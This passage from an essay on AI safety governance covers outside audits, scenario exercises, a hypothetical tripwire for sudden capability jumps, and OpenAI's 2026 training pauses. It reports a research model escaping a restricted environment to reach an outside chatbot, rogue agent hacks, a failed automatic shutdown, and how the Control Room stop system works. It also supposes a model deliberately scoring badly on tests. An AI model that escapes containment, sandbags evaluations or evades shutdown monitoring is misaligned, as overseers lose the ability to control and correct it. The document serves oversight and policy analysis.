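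Companies have since moved towards audits, at least formally. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. OpenAI has also backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. The important terms are those METR had to negotiate, such as which models auditors can run and what they can publish. Auditors who could lose a client by reporting a serious fault have a reason to soften how they describe it.

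Even an excellent audit may not question a company's official future, meaning the future its plans assume. An auditor hired to check whether the company follows its own rules can truthfully report that it does, without examining the rules' assumption that dangerous abilities will arrive slowly. For the auditor to catch this, the contract would have to cover the assumptions as well as the rules.

### What scenario exercises can add

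Scenario exercises are meant to expose those assumptions. The best-documented series about AI is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as leaders of governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. Races between players tended to destabilise the game. Players often negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the outcome abruptly.

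An executive can benefit from spending an afternoon experiencing these things in a game. They are weak evidence about what would happen outside it, because the designers chose how dangerous racing would be and the findings come from the facilitators' own observations. The game could still help reveal what players assume. If every team from one company races in its first turn, someone should ask whether a shared assumption led them to do so.

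Written scenarios can cover a wider range of futures. Britain's Government Office for Science produced five for AI in 2030, including "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI Disappoints". They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. A company could ask which of its planned safeguards it would regret in each scenario. If the plan works in only one, that scenario is probably the company's "official future", the one its planning already assumes.

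It is much less certain whether scenarios improve decisions. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments in which experts judged long-range investments. Working through several scenarios did not reliably reduce the experts' confidence, but it did move them towards more flexible options. Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who imagined many possible futures in detail came to think too many of them likely, so their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Even at Shell, most decision centres were slow to act on the planners' scenarios.

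A company should therefore use scenarios to find options worth keeping open, and estimate probabilities some other way. It could also rehearse emergencies. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included "safety drills" to test the company's response to an emergency, according to *A brief assessment of OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*. A company could send its on-call staff a copy of the 27 June alert without telling them it was a drill. That would reveal more about the company than another discussion of 2030.

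### Turning an assumption into a tripwire

People can rarely tell from a scenario when to act. A company can settle this by agreeing on a tripwire in advance, meaning an observation that would require it to change course. Google DeepMind's assumption that progress is approximately continuous is a good example of an assumption that could have a tripwire, because the company has written it down and its safety plan depends on it. The tripwire described below is hypothetical.

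| Part of the tripwire | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | Researchers can predict a new model's average score on a fixed set of broad tests from the computing power, data and research effort that went into it |
| The contrary observation | The score exceeds the prediction by more than three times the usual error, with surprises in at least three unrelated areas |
| Who watches | An evaluation team that does not report to the manager of the training run. It seals its predictions before it sees any results and gives a copy to an outside auditor |
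| Who may stop work | The evaluation team's on-call lead, without asking permission |
| What happens next | Training and staff use stop. The team repeats the tests on machines with no network connection, and engineers test the sandbox and monitoring again at the new level of ability |
| Who may restart it | A group that includes the head of safety and at least one outsider, after it has published its reasons inside the company |

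Requiring surprises in several areas allows for the narrow jumps that Google DeepMind's researchers already accept. The threshold of three times the usual error is meant to limit false alarms. Suppose past predictions have typically missed by 3 points, with normally distributed errors, and the team checks 20 versions of a model each year. If it stopped work whenever a score was at least 6 points above the prediction, it would have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A 9-point threshold would reduce that chance to about 3%. The team could use both thresholds, repeating the tests the same day at 6 points and stopping work at 9. Real errors rarely follow a normal distribution so closely, so the team should adjust these figures to its own record.

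Warnings can also fail because of the choice of measure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of ability limits. OpenAI suggests tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to compare over time, but it can improve smoothly while a particular skill appears suddenly. The proposal also leaves the exact limits open, which makes it easy to pass one without triggering a check.

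Someone will want to change the threshold. In 1973, the CIA's military analysts kept replacing one sign of war with the next, and a company a week from launch could do the same. So the rules should say that any change takes effect only with the next model.

This tripwire would miss some important failures. It would not go off if a model deliberately scored badly on the tests, or if progress came twice as fast but stayed predictable, since the score would match the extra research effort. The company would need a separate tripwire for speed, perhaps one that goes off when a model reaches a given level more than six months ahead of the safeguards planned for that level.

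### How OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work at least three times in 2026. The smallest pause involved a model for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

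The two larger pauses came in August and September. The August details are from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and most of the September ones are from TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity | A research model reached an outside chatbot from a restricted training environment on 20 September |
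| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and use with tools of the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | Until 1 October |
| Condition for restarting | Each piece of work had to meet new security requirements | OpenAI had to validate its fixes and finish more adversarial testing |

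The August pause came partly from something like a tripwire. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level, which was already in the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI says it was also prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, which had already done harm. The September pause also followed an escape. OpenAI decided never to resume training the model responsible, and planned a new run with better alignment training.

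*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause in training. But on 2 September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had also paused some training.

September was also the first public test of OpenAI's new rules for alerts. In August the company had said that if monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they were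 about two hours late.

The guidelines OpenAI published eight days later would not have fixed this on their own. They require an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, but someone acknowledged this one almost immediately. A safer rule would stop the run unless a named person records a reason to continue.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a model's output. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on the company's research computers and halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the system, a monitor stops a job by sending its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35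 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request, so a fault stops research instead of leaving it unguarded.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. In September, detection took up to 15 minutes and the rest took more than two and a half hours. With Control Room and 30 minutes of human deliberation, the same run would have lasted about 46 minutes from the escape. OpenAI's newer rules remove the need for a human decision in the clearest cases. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report from 日本時事新聞, says that work now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. That would cut the total to about 16 minutes, nearly all of it for detection.
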